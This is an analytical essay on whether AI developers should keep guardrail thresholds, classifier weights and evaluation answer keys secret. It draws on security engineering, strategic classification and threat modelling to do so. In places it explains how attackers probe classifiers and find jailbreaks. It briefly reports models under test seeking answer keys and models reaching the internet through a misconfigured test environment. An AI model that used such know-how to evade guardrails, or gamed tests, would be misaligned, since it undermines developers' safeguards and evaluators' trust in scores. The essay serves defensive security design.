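# Keeping guardrail thresholds, classifier parameters and evaluation keys secret at AI developers

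## The secrets, and the people they might be kept from

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, put filters around them before selling access. A capable model can help with a term paper and also, in principle, with making a nerve agent or malware. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round this training, so the filters add another layer of protection. Such filters are called guardrails, a term that covers any component around or inside a model that blocks, flags or changes its inputs or outputs. Many guardrails use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, and act when the score exceeds a set threshold.

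Developers also test their models, often on questions whose answers they keep secret, because a model trained on the answers will appear to have abilities it lacks.

Guardrails and evaluations both depend on values that somebody might want to keep secret. A person who knows where a guardrail triggers can try to stay just below that point, and a person with the answer key can pass a test without having the skill it measures. Developers have published a good deal about how their guardrails work, but very little about how they protect the settings or whether the settings need protecting. Much of the reasoning about secrecy therefore has to come from general security engineering instead of documented practice at AI companies.

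### One request through a guarded system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that screens both prompts and answers. Suppose a student asks a chatbot that uses this system how to purify a solvent. An input classifier first scores the question. If the score exceeds the input threshold, the system refuses and the question never reaches the model. Otherwise the model starts to answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every token, an output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as a score exceeds the output threshold. If none does, the student gets the complete answer and doesn't notice the screening.

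*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a formula for deciding whether to act. Given a score s between 0 and 1 and a threshold τ, the decision is 1 (act) if s > τ and 0 (carry on) otherwise.

The last stage is monitoring the logs after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards the company switched on with Claude Opus 4, describes offline systems that do this. They have more time and computing power than the live classifiers, so they can be more accurate, but they run too late to stop an answer. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that got through and to estimate how often the live classifiers stop legitimate work.

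The business whose software sent the request sees little of this. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers, describes a refusal as an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal", usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation. The sample response contains no score or threshold. Depending on the category, a flagged request may go to a less capable model instead of being blocked.

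Newer systems have more stages and so more settings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway while it writes. The probe scores all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. In a trial on a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

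The Google cascade has two thresholds on the probe alone. A request passes if its score is below the lower threshold, the system acts if the score is above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. So a developer's claim to keep "the threshold" secret is unclear unless the developer specifies which one.

All of this depends on the code that acts on the scores. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. In fact, a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. Keeping the scores or thresholds secret would not have prevented this.

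### What moving a threshold does

The threshold determines which mistakes a classifier makes. The guardrail can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. The scores in this table are invented.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil asks what an acid is | No | 0.08 | Pass | Pass |
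| Historian asks how inspectors verify a weapons treaty | No | 0.66 | Pass | Pass |
| Pharmacist asks when a drug becomes toxic | No | 0.74 | Block (wrong) | Pass |
| Safety officer asks which chemicals must not mix | No | 0.83 | Block (wrong) | Pass |
| Weapons request disguised as a riddle | Yes | 0.62 | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
| Weapons request inside a long story | Yes | 0.86 | Block | Pass (wrong) |
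| Weapons request in a second language | Yes | 0.93 | Block | Block |
| Weapons request in plain words | Yes | 0.98 | Block | Block |

At a threshold of 0.70, the guardrail wrongly blocks two harmless requests and misses one harmful one. Without any change to the classifier, raising the threshold to 0.90 would let the pharmacist's and the safety officer's requests through but miss a second harmful one, and lowering it to 0.60 would catch the riddle but also block the historian's request.

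Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured this trade-off on public collections of email. With Claude Sonnet 4 supplying the scores, a stricter way of setting the cut-off reduced the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall, the share of bad messages caught, fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate left recall at 56.4%, which they considered too low to deploy. Email differs greatly from weapons chemistry, so the numbers don't carry over, but the same trade-off should apply.

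Developers care about small differences in the false-positive rate because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service handles a million requests a day and a hundred of them are dangerous, a 1% false-positive rate means wrongly blocking about 10,000 harmless ones. The early prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to testers was designed mainly for robustness and refused around 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Thresholds account for only part of that improvement, since the team also changed the training data and the list of topics to block.

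They chose the later thresholds by trying combinations for the input and output classifiers and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with the heaviest weight on false positives in benign traffic. In either case, the threshold reflects a judgement about how much inconvenience to accept for how much safety, which is one reason outsiders may want to know it.

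For some guardrails, keeping the threshold secret would hide very little. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs a score directly with one that first writes out its reasoning, and reports that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were zero or one. Adjusting that guard's threshold would therefore change almost none of its decisions.

### Three kinds of secret

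Thresholds are the smallest of these secrets. Each is a few digits long, so an employee who has seen one can remember it.

Classifier parameters are the learned numbers, or weights, that determine a classifier's scores, and the space they take up varies widely. The smaller of the two openly available Google Gemma models that Cunningham and colleagues use has about 4 billion parameters, so a classifier of that size takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A probe on the larger model, using their figures of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, needs about 188,000 weights. These take up less than 400 kilobytes and would fit in an email attachment.

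A secret's size affects which defences work. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, reasoning that a thief would need a long time to move such a large file and would probably set off an alarm. The same limit could slow the theft of an 8-gigabyte classifier, but it would not protect a threshold and would do very little to protect a probe. But a stolen probe is less useful on its own, because computing its scores requires the activations of the model it monitors.

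Keeping a threshold secret may achieve little once the classifier's parameters have leaked. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of their systems to produce a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public set of conversations. Anyone who obtained one of those classifiers could run it over the same conversations and work out roughly where the threshold lies.

An evaluation key is a secret that scores or unlocks a test. It may be a list of correct answers or a rubric, meaning a marking scheme. For their ten test questions, Sharma and colleagues used rubrics that listed the points a harmful answer would contain, and an attempt counted as a success if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. Testers learned which of their answers had passed but not the scores. Even so, the most successful attempts mostly exploited the marking, for instance with very long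 answers that picked up points through sheer volume. Rubrics like these run to a few pages of text. If the evaluator encrypts the file, the cryptographic key that opens it is an evaluation key too, and typically 32 bytes long. (In homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, "evaluation key" means something else, a value that is public by design: Albrecht, Chase and colleagues (2018), in *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, give it to whoever does the computing and assume that an attacker has it too.)

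Anthropic's researchers have published some details of their safeguards and kept others secret. Cunningham and colleagues print the 0.55 and 0.45 weights, but in their main text they describe thresholds by the results they produce and don't give the values. Sharma and colleagues explained the system's architecture to the people attacking it, but say that their paper omits certain details "to preserve system security". Cryptographers would want to know how much the system's security depends on those details, since Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when everything except its key is public.

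### Who the other parties are

The developer trains the model and builds its guardrails. An operator runs a deployed AI system for its own purposes or its own users. If a hospital builds an assistant for its nurses on Claude, the hospital is the operator and the nurses are users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface and the end users. An evaluator writes or runs tests of the model, and may work for the developer, a government institute or an independent firm. Often there is also a cloud host, the company whose data centres run the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, although it calls everyone who submits inputs a "user", including businesses.

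In the EU's AI Act, the developer is roughly a "provider" and the operator roughly a "deployer", according to the definitions reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 3*. But the Act's own term "operator" covers both, as a table from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, shows. A contract that promises to keep something from "operators" should therefore define the term.

How much an operator could find out depends mostly on whose computers run the model and the guardrails. In a hosted deployment, they belong to the developer or a cloud provider under its control. The hospital can learn about the guardrail from the answers and refusals it gets back, but it can't open the guardrail's files. The cloud host has those files on its hardware, so Anthropic requires third-party partners to match its own security controls, such as access approvals and code review by several people.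 It also keeps its live classifiers consistent across those environments.

In an operator-run deployment, the hospital installs the model and the guardrails on its own servers. Its administrators can ordinarily copy the classifier, read the threshold in the configuration file, and try a million prompts overnight without the developer finding out. Enclaves are an attempt to change this by using protected areas of a processor whose memory the machine's owner should not be able to read. The administrators could also run the model without the guardrails. Anthropic says it guards its model weights for much the same reason, since a thief who ran them on outside machines would escape its monitoring and safeguards.

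Operators don't all get the same treatment either. Anthropic exempts some customers from certain classifier actions after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. A developer that trusts a laboratory enough to relax a guardrail for it might reasonably tell that laboratory more about how the guardrail works.

### Reading a value and changing it

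Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (others cannot read a value) from integrity (others cannot change it unnoticed). People who ask for a threshold to be "protected" often want one of these but get the other.

If the developer tells the hospital that the guardrail's threshold is 0.70, the threshold is no longer confidential from the hospital. In a hosted deployment its integrity is still protected, because the setting is on machines the hospital doesn't control and can't be changed by the hospital. If the setting were in an unprotected file on the hospital's own server, an administrator could change it to 1.00, and the guardrail would never act because no score can exceed 1.00.

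Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. An administrator who can't read an encrypted settings file may still be able to replace it with last year's copy, which may have a laxer threshold. For some values, a developer may care a lot about such tampering and very little about who can read them. Secrecy probably matters more than tampering for an answer key, because a test loses much of its value once the answers leak.

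Developers and anyone judging their claims therefore have to consider, for each value, whether it needs hiding, from which of these parties, and how sure anyone can be that it stays hidden.

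## Deciding what should be secret at all

Protecting a secret takes work, and any protection that depends on the secret fails when it leaks. A developer should therefore ask what hiding a threshold or an answer key would achieve before choosing how to protect it. Cryptographers have faced the same question since the nineteenth century and have chosen to hide very little.

### Why cryptographers publish nearly everything

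In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists in English. One is that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it, and the next is that the correspondents should be able to remember and change the key easily. The French army was then using a code dictionary, and Kerckhoffs objected that so many people held copies that the enemy might capture one in any battle. Reprinting a dictionary for a whole army is a big job, whereas two correspondents can just agree on a new key.

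In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system in use. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out eventually. Cryptographers now call it Shannon's maxim. Under this assumption, the enemy still doesn't know which key the sender picked. According to Shannon, a cipher's secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have picked, so a system with only one possible key has no secrecy.

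Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied similar reasoning to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which Levchenko (2017) was still showing to computer security students in *CSE 127*. Under their principle of open design, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and never on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without compromising it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, which matters for a guardrail that a developer installs on many operators' servers.

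All of these writers leave room for a secret key. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare the debates about openness in security and in AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They also concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to work out how it works. They don't ask anyone to publish every detail, but they object to using obscurity as the main protection. They argue that this is risky, that it can give the owner a false sense of security, and that decades of experience show opacity tends to weaken designs.

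A developer can reasonably argue that its guardrail held up against testers who knew how it worked, and still keep the threshold private. Arguing that the guardrail is safe because nobody knows the threshold is the kind of reasoning Kerckhoffs rejected. Sharma and colleagues were closer to the first position, since their testers knew the architecture.

### Four tests of a good secret

Cryptographers can publish their designs because their keys make unusually good secrets. The works above suggest that a value should have four properties before anyone relies on hiding it.

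- It is hard to guess. This follows from Shannon's point that secrecy comes from the alternatives.
- Using it does not reveal it. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to determine the right one.
- Its owner can replace it cheaply. Petitcolas generalises Kerckhoffs's principles to any security system: every secret is a potential source of breakage, so there should be few of them and they should be easy to replace.
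- Its loss does not expose the design. This is the benefit of separating keys from mechanisms, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If a thief learns only the key, a new key restores the protection.

The table applies these tests to the values that AI developers and evaluators might want to hide.

| Value | Hard to guess? | Stays hidden in use? | Cheap to replace? | Design safe if it leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
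| Cryptographic key | Yes | Yes, with a sound cipher | Mostly | Yes |
| Threshold | No | Not for long | Partly | Mostly |
| Classifier parameters | Yes, but a rough copy may do | Partly | Partly | No |
| Answer key | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

A random 32-byte cryptographic key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and with a sound cipher it can encrypt many messages without being revealed. Generating a new key takes a moment, though deploying it everywhere takes longer. Someone who steals the old key can read whatever it protected but learns nothing new about the cipher, which was already public.

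Thresholds make much worse secrets. At two decimal places there are only 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and most of them would make the guardrail useless. If the developer can tolerate the mistakes only at thresholds from 0.68 to 0.75, only eight values remain. Changing the threshold takes seconds, but the new value has to be one of the same eight, so an attacker who knew the old one already has a good idea of the new one. Each request that visibly passes or fails also gives the attacker a little more information. However, a stolen threshold reveals little about the rest of the guardrail, because a value such as 0.70 is useless to someone who can't compute the scores.

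A classifier's billions of parameters are too many to guess, but an attacker may need only a copy that behaves similarly. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015), a paper on people who adapt to automated decisions, points out that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A thief who has the parameters themselves can run the classifier and search for its blind spots in private. Training a replacement may not take long. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on a classifier that anyone can download, gives a training time of 31 hours on two H100 processors for a version with 4 billion parameters and 8 hours for a version with 0.8 billion, not counting the work of assembling the training data and testing the result. But a replacement trained on the same data would probably share many of the old classifier's blind spots,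 so attacks prepared on the stolen copy might keep working.

An answer key is hard to guess without the skill being tested. Blind guessing on a hundred four-option questions gets about 25 right. Someone who can solve the questions can rebuild the key, but this does no harm unless they pass it on. A total score reveals little of the key, while marks for each question reveal a lot. The main difficulty is replacing a leaked key, because experts have to write and check new questions, and scores on the new test may not be comparable with scores on the old one. Anyone who sees a leaked rubric also learns exactly what the markers reward.

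Only the cryptographic key does well on every test in the table, but that doesn't mean developers should publish everything else. Answer keys probably need secrecy the most, because an evaluation has little else to protect it. Since they do poorly in the table, the evaluator also needs a plan for when they leak. Thresholds do poorly too. Hiding one may still inconvenience an attacker, but the guardrail should work almost as well when the attacker knows the number.

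### What hiding a value buys

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone accepted open design, especially people used to military security. Some of those who agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on ignorance still wanted to keep it secret, because secrecy could make breaking in harder and, above all, make detection more likely. This seems plausible for a hosted guardrail. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can test prompts on their own computer, but without one they have to use the developer's servers, where the developer can log the attempts.

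When thresholds and classifier parameters are secret, attackers have to probe the system to find them, which slows them down and leaves evidence in the logs. The value of that evidence depends on whether anyone reads the logs and can tell an attack from legitimate use, such as a pharmacist rephrasing a question after a wrongful refusal. The delay is hard to measure, and an employee could end it immediately by leaking the parameters. A developer that relies on detection should therefore be able to say how often it has caught someone probing.

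Secrecy can also give developers time to fix flaws, and even people who favour openness accept it for this purpose. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that allows for a fix. The secrecy is therefore temporary, unlike that of a permanently hidden threshold. Hall and colleagues describe a widely held view among security researchers that flaws should be disclosed in stages like these and eventually made public. They also stress that the weakness is in the system, not the published attack, so an attacker may find it anyway.

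Disclosure of vulnerabilities may need to be delayed longer for AI than for ordinary software. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI is more like biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. If a jailbreak exploits a missing check in the code, the developer can patch it and let the finder publish. If it exploits something the classifier hasn't learned, the repair may take several rounds of training, and there is a reason to keep the details private until it is finished.

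### What publishing it buys

The main argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. When the US standards institute NIST chooses a new cryptographic algorithm, it requires full public descriptions of the candidates and invites anyone to attack them. Companies then use the algorithms that survive, sometimes in products whose design is otherwise secret. An AI developer could do the same with guardrails by publishing the method and hiding a few settings.

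Hall and colleagues also discuss anonymised data. Companies and public bodies released records such as Netflix viewing histories with people's names removed, and researchers then showed that they could still identify some of the people. Experts had voiced doubts earlier, but practice changed because of these demonstrations. This history supports outside scrutiny, but it also shows a risk of disclosure, since nobody could take back the data. Similarly, a developer can publish secret classifier parameters later but can't make them secret again once they are public. This seems like a good reason to start with the less revealing option when the arguments are otherwise close.

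Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found. They add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research this requires. A little-known guardrail, once published, might well attract more attackers than reviewers.

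Openness also lets other people repeat a measurement. The abstract of *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model a false-positive rate of 3.5%, but a table later in the report gives 4.7%. Because Astroware released the parameters, someone with the same test prompts and thresholds could rerun the test to see which figure is right. With a closed classifier, outsiders would have to ask the developer. A developer can get some of this benefit by letting a chosen auditor run the tests, though everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

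Operators benefit in a more practical way. Hall and colleagues argue that when designers state what a system does and doesn't protect against, its users can plan for failures. A hospital that knows its guardrail sometimes blocks questions about drug doses can make sure nurses have a pharmacist to call. It may not need the threshold to do this. An estimate of how many dosing questions the guardrail will wrongly block would be more useful to the hospital than knowing that the threshold is 0.70, and much less useful to an attacker.

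### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

The case for secrecy is in one respect stronger for guardrails than for ciphers, because a measure may stop working once people know what it measures, whereas a cipher works just as well after everyone has read the algorithm. Hall and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and they include guardrails among the places where AI developers use such measures. They know of no good parallel in security research. They still see important benefits in disclosure, since a description of an AI system without its metrics leaves out much of how it works.

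Hardt and colleagues model this kind of gaming as a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who stands for the people being classified, reads it and changes whatever is worth changing to get a better result. For example, loan applicants might open extra credit cards if that raises their score, even though it doesn't make them more likely to repay. Jury tries to choose a classifier that will still be accurate after everyone has adapted. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because classifiers leak and outsiders can learn them, but they allow that good performance may require secrecy in some cases.

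Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examined what happens when Jury hides the rule and people have to estimate it. In the model, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and denial is worth −1, so turning a denial into an approval is worth any cost below 2. Write f for the real rule and f̂ for the applicants' estimate of it. The error rate err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom f classifies wrongly after they have adapted to f̂. The price of opacity is then

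err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

which is the error rate with a hidden rule minus the error rate with a published one. If it is positive, hiding the rule makes the decisions worse.

Suppose that people with a true score of 50 or more repay their loans, and that anyone finds it worth the effort to raise their score by up to 10 points, but no more. The lender expects this and sets the threshold at 60.

| True score | Repays? | Rule published | Rule hidden, applicants guess 55 | Rule hidden, applicants guess 65 |
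|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | No | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 47 | No | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 52 | Yes | Approve | Deny (wrong) | Deny (wrong) |
| 57 | Yes | Approve | Deny (wrong) | Approve |
| 63 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |

If the lender publishes the rule, the applicants at 52 and 57 raise their scores to 60 and get their loans, while the one at 47 can't reach 60 and doesn't try. The lender makes no mistakes. If the lender hides the rule and everyone guesses that the cutoff is 55, the applicant at 52 stops at 55 and the one at 57 sees no reason to act. The lender turns both away, so the price of opacity is 2/5. If everyone guesses 65, the applicant at 57 raises their score to 65 and gets the loan, but the one at 52 thinks 65 is out of reach and doesn't try. The price of opacity is then 1/5.

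Hiding the rule can also help. Suppose the lender had carelessly set the threshold at 55. If the lender published that rule, the applicant at 47 could reach the threshold and get a loan they wouldn't repay. If the lender hid the rule and everyone guessed 50, this applicant would stop at 50 and fail. But the applicant at 52 would also fail, because they would see no need to add points. In a pool with many more applicants like the one at 47 than the one at 52, hiding the rule would reduce the number of mistakes.

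Ghalme and colleagues show that hiding a lender's decision rule must do harm if it changes more than twice as many decisions as the published rule gets wrong. Let E be the share of people whose decision changes when the lender hides the rule, and let e be the error rate of the published rule. Hiding the rule can correct only the published rule's mistakes, so it corrects at most e. The rest of E, at least E − e, are people who get a wrong decision instead of a right one. The error rate therefore rises by at least E − 2e. If the published rule is wrong about 2% of people and hiding it changes the decision for 10%, the error rate rises by at least 6 percentage points.

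They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw the outcomes of some other requests, estimated the rule from them, and adjusted features such as available credit. Hiding the rule increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few outcomes, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few outcomes, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under the hidden one. Applicants with few social connections, and so few outcomes to learn from, did worst. Real people might adapt less neatly than simulated applicants, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

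Much of the damage arises because a lender that hides its rule can no longer predict what applicants will do. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who could predict this would again be able to learn a suitable rule. A rule can also be partly disclosed. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), which credits Ghalme and colleagues as the first to show that secrecy can make a classifier perform worse, describes a model in which people respond to a randomly shifted version of the classifier. A developer that tells operators "our threshold is around 0.7" would put them in a similar position.

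The model fits ordinary operators fairly well. A hospital whose pharmacists keep getting refusals resembles the applicant at 52, since the developer would like to let its requests through. The hospital can add context to its prompts, such as who is asking and why, but if it doesn't know the rule, it may add too little or give up. Large operators can learn a good deal about the rule from their own logs while small ones can't, which resembles the inequality in the loan simulations. But the argument for publishing the rule works only if the developer has chosen one that allows for this kind of adaptation. Otherwise, publishing it may mostly help the wrong requests get through.

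The model fits malicious attackers poorly. It assumes people stop when the effort outweighs the value of a loan to them, which keeps the applicant at 47 out. Someone trying to build a weapon may put in far more effort. If the applicant at 47 could add 20 points instead of 10, the published rule would let them in. Contestant also moves only once, whereas an attacker can try again after a hundred failures. The error rate also gives a refused pharmacist the same weight as a successful weapons request, which no developer would accept. So the price of opacity supports telling legitimate operators more, but it is a poor argument for telling everyone.

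### Guardrails that anyone can download

Some developers have published their classifiers. In late October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with the parameters free to download. Nolan (2025) explains in a Fortune article, *OpenAI's new safety tools*, that these classifiers apply a written policy to each text, so a business can change its rules by editing a document instead of retraining a model. This partly resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of mechanism and key, since the model is public and the business can keep its policy private. But a policy is a weak key, because an attacker can guess some of its rules, such as a ban on help with nerve agents, without seeing the document.

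David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that the release would help attackers as well as defenders and make it easier to develop ways around "the classifiers and other similar safeguards". An attacker who has the parameters can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one works. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes succeed against closed ones, so the release could also affect developers who have published nothing.

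OpenAI's representatives referred Nolan to the company's announcement and technical report, but two outside researchers defended the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain but, in the long run, defences that are hard to get around. He also thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own models low because it has other safeguards. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined jailbreakers will probably succeed anyway, so it makes sense to give developers something that stops the less determined. He said his group had recently come across a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time.

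Trager's argument is reasonable for attackers who would have succeeded anyway. It leaves out those who might fail against a closed classifier but succeed if they could practise on a downloaded copy, and nobody in the article estimates how many of them there are. The 95% figure comes from a remark to a reporter in 2025, with no details of the method, so it is weak evidence about more recent guardrails. Mavroudis's prediction depends on repairs reaching the people who need them. OpenAI can update a classifier on its own servers, but a hospital that has downloaded one has to install the new version itself.

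*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a more recent attempt, from July 2026. Astroware based its training method on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and released the resulting models, which check prompts but not answers. Each category of harm has its own threshold, which the server loads when it runs the classifier, so the thresholds are separate from the parameters. In Astroware's own tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average score in those tests was better than that of every other open classifier compared, including some many times larger.

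These results suggest that a small developer can publish a competitive classifier, which helps operators who can't train their own. They don't settle Krueger's objection, because a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker with the parameters can keep changing a prompt until it gets through. An operator who relies on a downloaded classifier should assume that somebody has already done this, and should back it up with a safeguard that attackers can't test against beforehand, such as human review of suspicious accounts.

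## Writing the threat model

Anyone can study a classifier that is free to download, but the developer of a closed one has to work out who could learn what about it. The usual method is a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they could do. Security teams write one before choosing defences, because a measure that stops a stranger may do nothing against an employee.

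### Five columns

A table with five columns is enough for guardrail and evaluation secrets. The columns are the secret, the adversary, their motive, the access they already have, and the harm if they learn the secret. Each row covers one secret and one adversary. "Operators might learn our settings" is too vague for a row, because an operator could estimate a threshold from refusals but would need the files to get the classifier's parameters.

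Access comes in roughly five levels.

| Access | What the adversary sees | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Whether each of their requests passed | Trial and error |
| Scores | The classifier's number for each request | Telling whether a refused prompt came close |
| Logs | Other people's requests and the outcomes | Learning from attempts they didn't make |
| Files | Parameters, settings, answer keys | Copying them and testing prompts in private |
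| Physical machine | The hardware that runs the system | Trying to read its memory or replace its software |

Attackers can learn much more from scores than from verdicts alone. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and an attacker rewords a prompt so that its score falls from 0.95 to 0.72. Both versions are refused, so an attacker who sees only verdicts learns little. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the rewording nearly worked and can continue in the same direction.

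People don't always gain these levels of access in order. A support engineer may be able to read logs but not open the classifier's files, and a data centre technician may handle a machine without permission to read anything on it.

The harm column should contain only the extra harm from learning the secret. An engineer who can switch the guardrail off gains nothing from knowing the threshold, so hiding it from that engineer is wasted effort. If an adversary could also change the value, the table should include that too.

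### The adversaries

Outside users normally see only a guardrail's verdicts. Anthropic's 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 focuses on people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want help making a weapon. Experts told the company that useful help would mostly take repeated exchanges over a long time. Its safeguards therefore aim more to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many requests, than to prevent the leak of any single fact. On this reasoning, a user who learns the threshold and gets one answer past it gains little, and the harm depends on how much knowing the threshold speeds up the search for a jailbreak that keeps working.

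That search is becoming faster anyway. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic describes an automated system for attacking its own bioweapons classifiers. Across eight test questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months. The update doesn't specify whether the system could see scores, so an outsider who sees only verdicts might do worse. Even so, a developer that relies on attackers being slow should check that assumption regularly.

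An operator that wants fewer refusals is usually trying to get work done. It sees the guardrail's verdicts for all its users, while each user sees only their own, and it can log those verdicts. A hospital that works out what triggers the guardrail will probably reword its prompts, which does little harm if the new wording only makes the purpose clearer. But the hospital might find a standard opening paragraph that lowers the guardrail's score for every prompt. Everyone using its assistant would then face fewer refusals, including anyone with bad intentions.

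Someone who steals the hospital's account can see what the hospital sees, which may include anything the developer has told it. An exemption may be the most valuable thing to steal. Anthropic monitors the customers it has exempted from certain classifier actions and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse. Until it switches them back on, someone using a stolen exempt account doesn't need to know the threshold for those actions. Before sharing a secret with an operator, a developer should consider what would happen if the operator's least careful employee had their password stolen.

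The cloud host has the files and the physical machine. The company itself risks losing a lot of business if it steals from a customer, although some cloud companies also develop competing models. A rogue technician, an intruder in the host's systems or a government that can give the host orders may be a more plausible threat.

Ordinary insiders work for the developer but can't open the systems that hold the secret. They may still learn a lot from internal documents. Anthropic, for example, removes some passages from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. Insiders may also have a way around the guardrail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on the contractors'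 chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A contractor who wanted a forbidden answer during that time did not need to know the threshold.

A privileged insider can open those systems or get permission to. The insider changing a threshold is a bigger danger than the insider reading it. But just reading classifier parameters or answer keys is enough to do serious harm, because nobody can recall a copy once it has left the company.

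An intelligence service might hack the developer, recruit a privileged insider or pressure a cloud host. It would probably rather have the main model's weights than the classifier's, because someone who runs a stolen model has no guardrail to get past. It might still want the classifier to help it misuse the hosted model without setting off alarms. Anthropic reports that it has seen coordinated, sophisticated efforts to misuse its systems for espionage.

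The model under test belongs in the table too if it can run programs or browse the web. Training that rewards high scores may be enough to make it look for the answers, even without anything like a human motive. An answer key in a folder the model can open is no longer secret from it. Evaluators can also be wrong about what a model can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that got onto the internet because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly.

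Sometimes the developer is the adversary. An independent evaluator may want to hide a test from the company whose model it is testing, because a good result helps sell the model, and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may spare the company the cost of extra safeguards. In a hosted deployment, the evaluator has to send its questions, though not the answer key, to the developer's servers, and the developer can then find them in its logs. Even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, it may later train on logged requests. The next model's training data may then include the test questions, which would make a rise in its score hard to interpret.

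### Why operators are different

An ordinary attacker is anonymous, wants something the developer will never agree to and loses little by being caught. An operator has signed a contract with the developer, which knows who it is and can warn it, audit it, sue it or close its account. These threats won't stop a determined spy, but they should influence a hospital that depends on the service. The developer can therefore rely on the contract for some of the protection that would have to come from secrecy against a stranger.

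The operator also has legitimate needs, and hiding the rule can interfere with them, as it did for the creditworthy loan applicants. The harm column covers only what happens if the secret gets out, so whoever fills in an operator's row should also note what happens if it stays secret.

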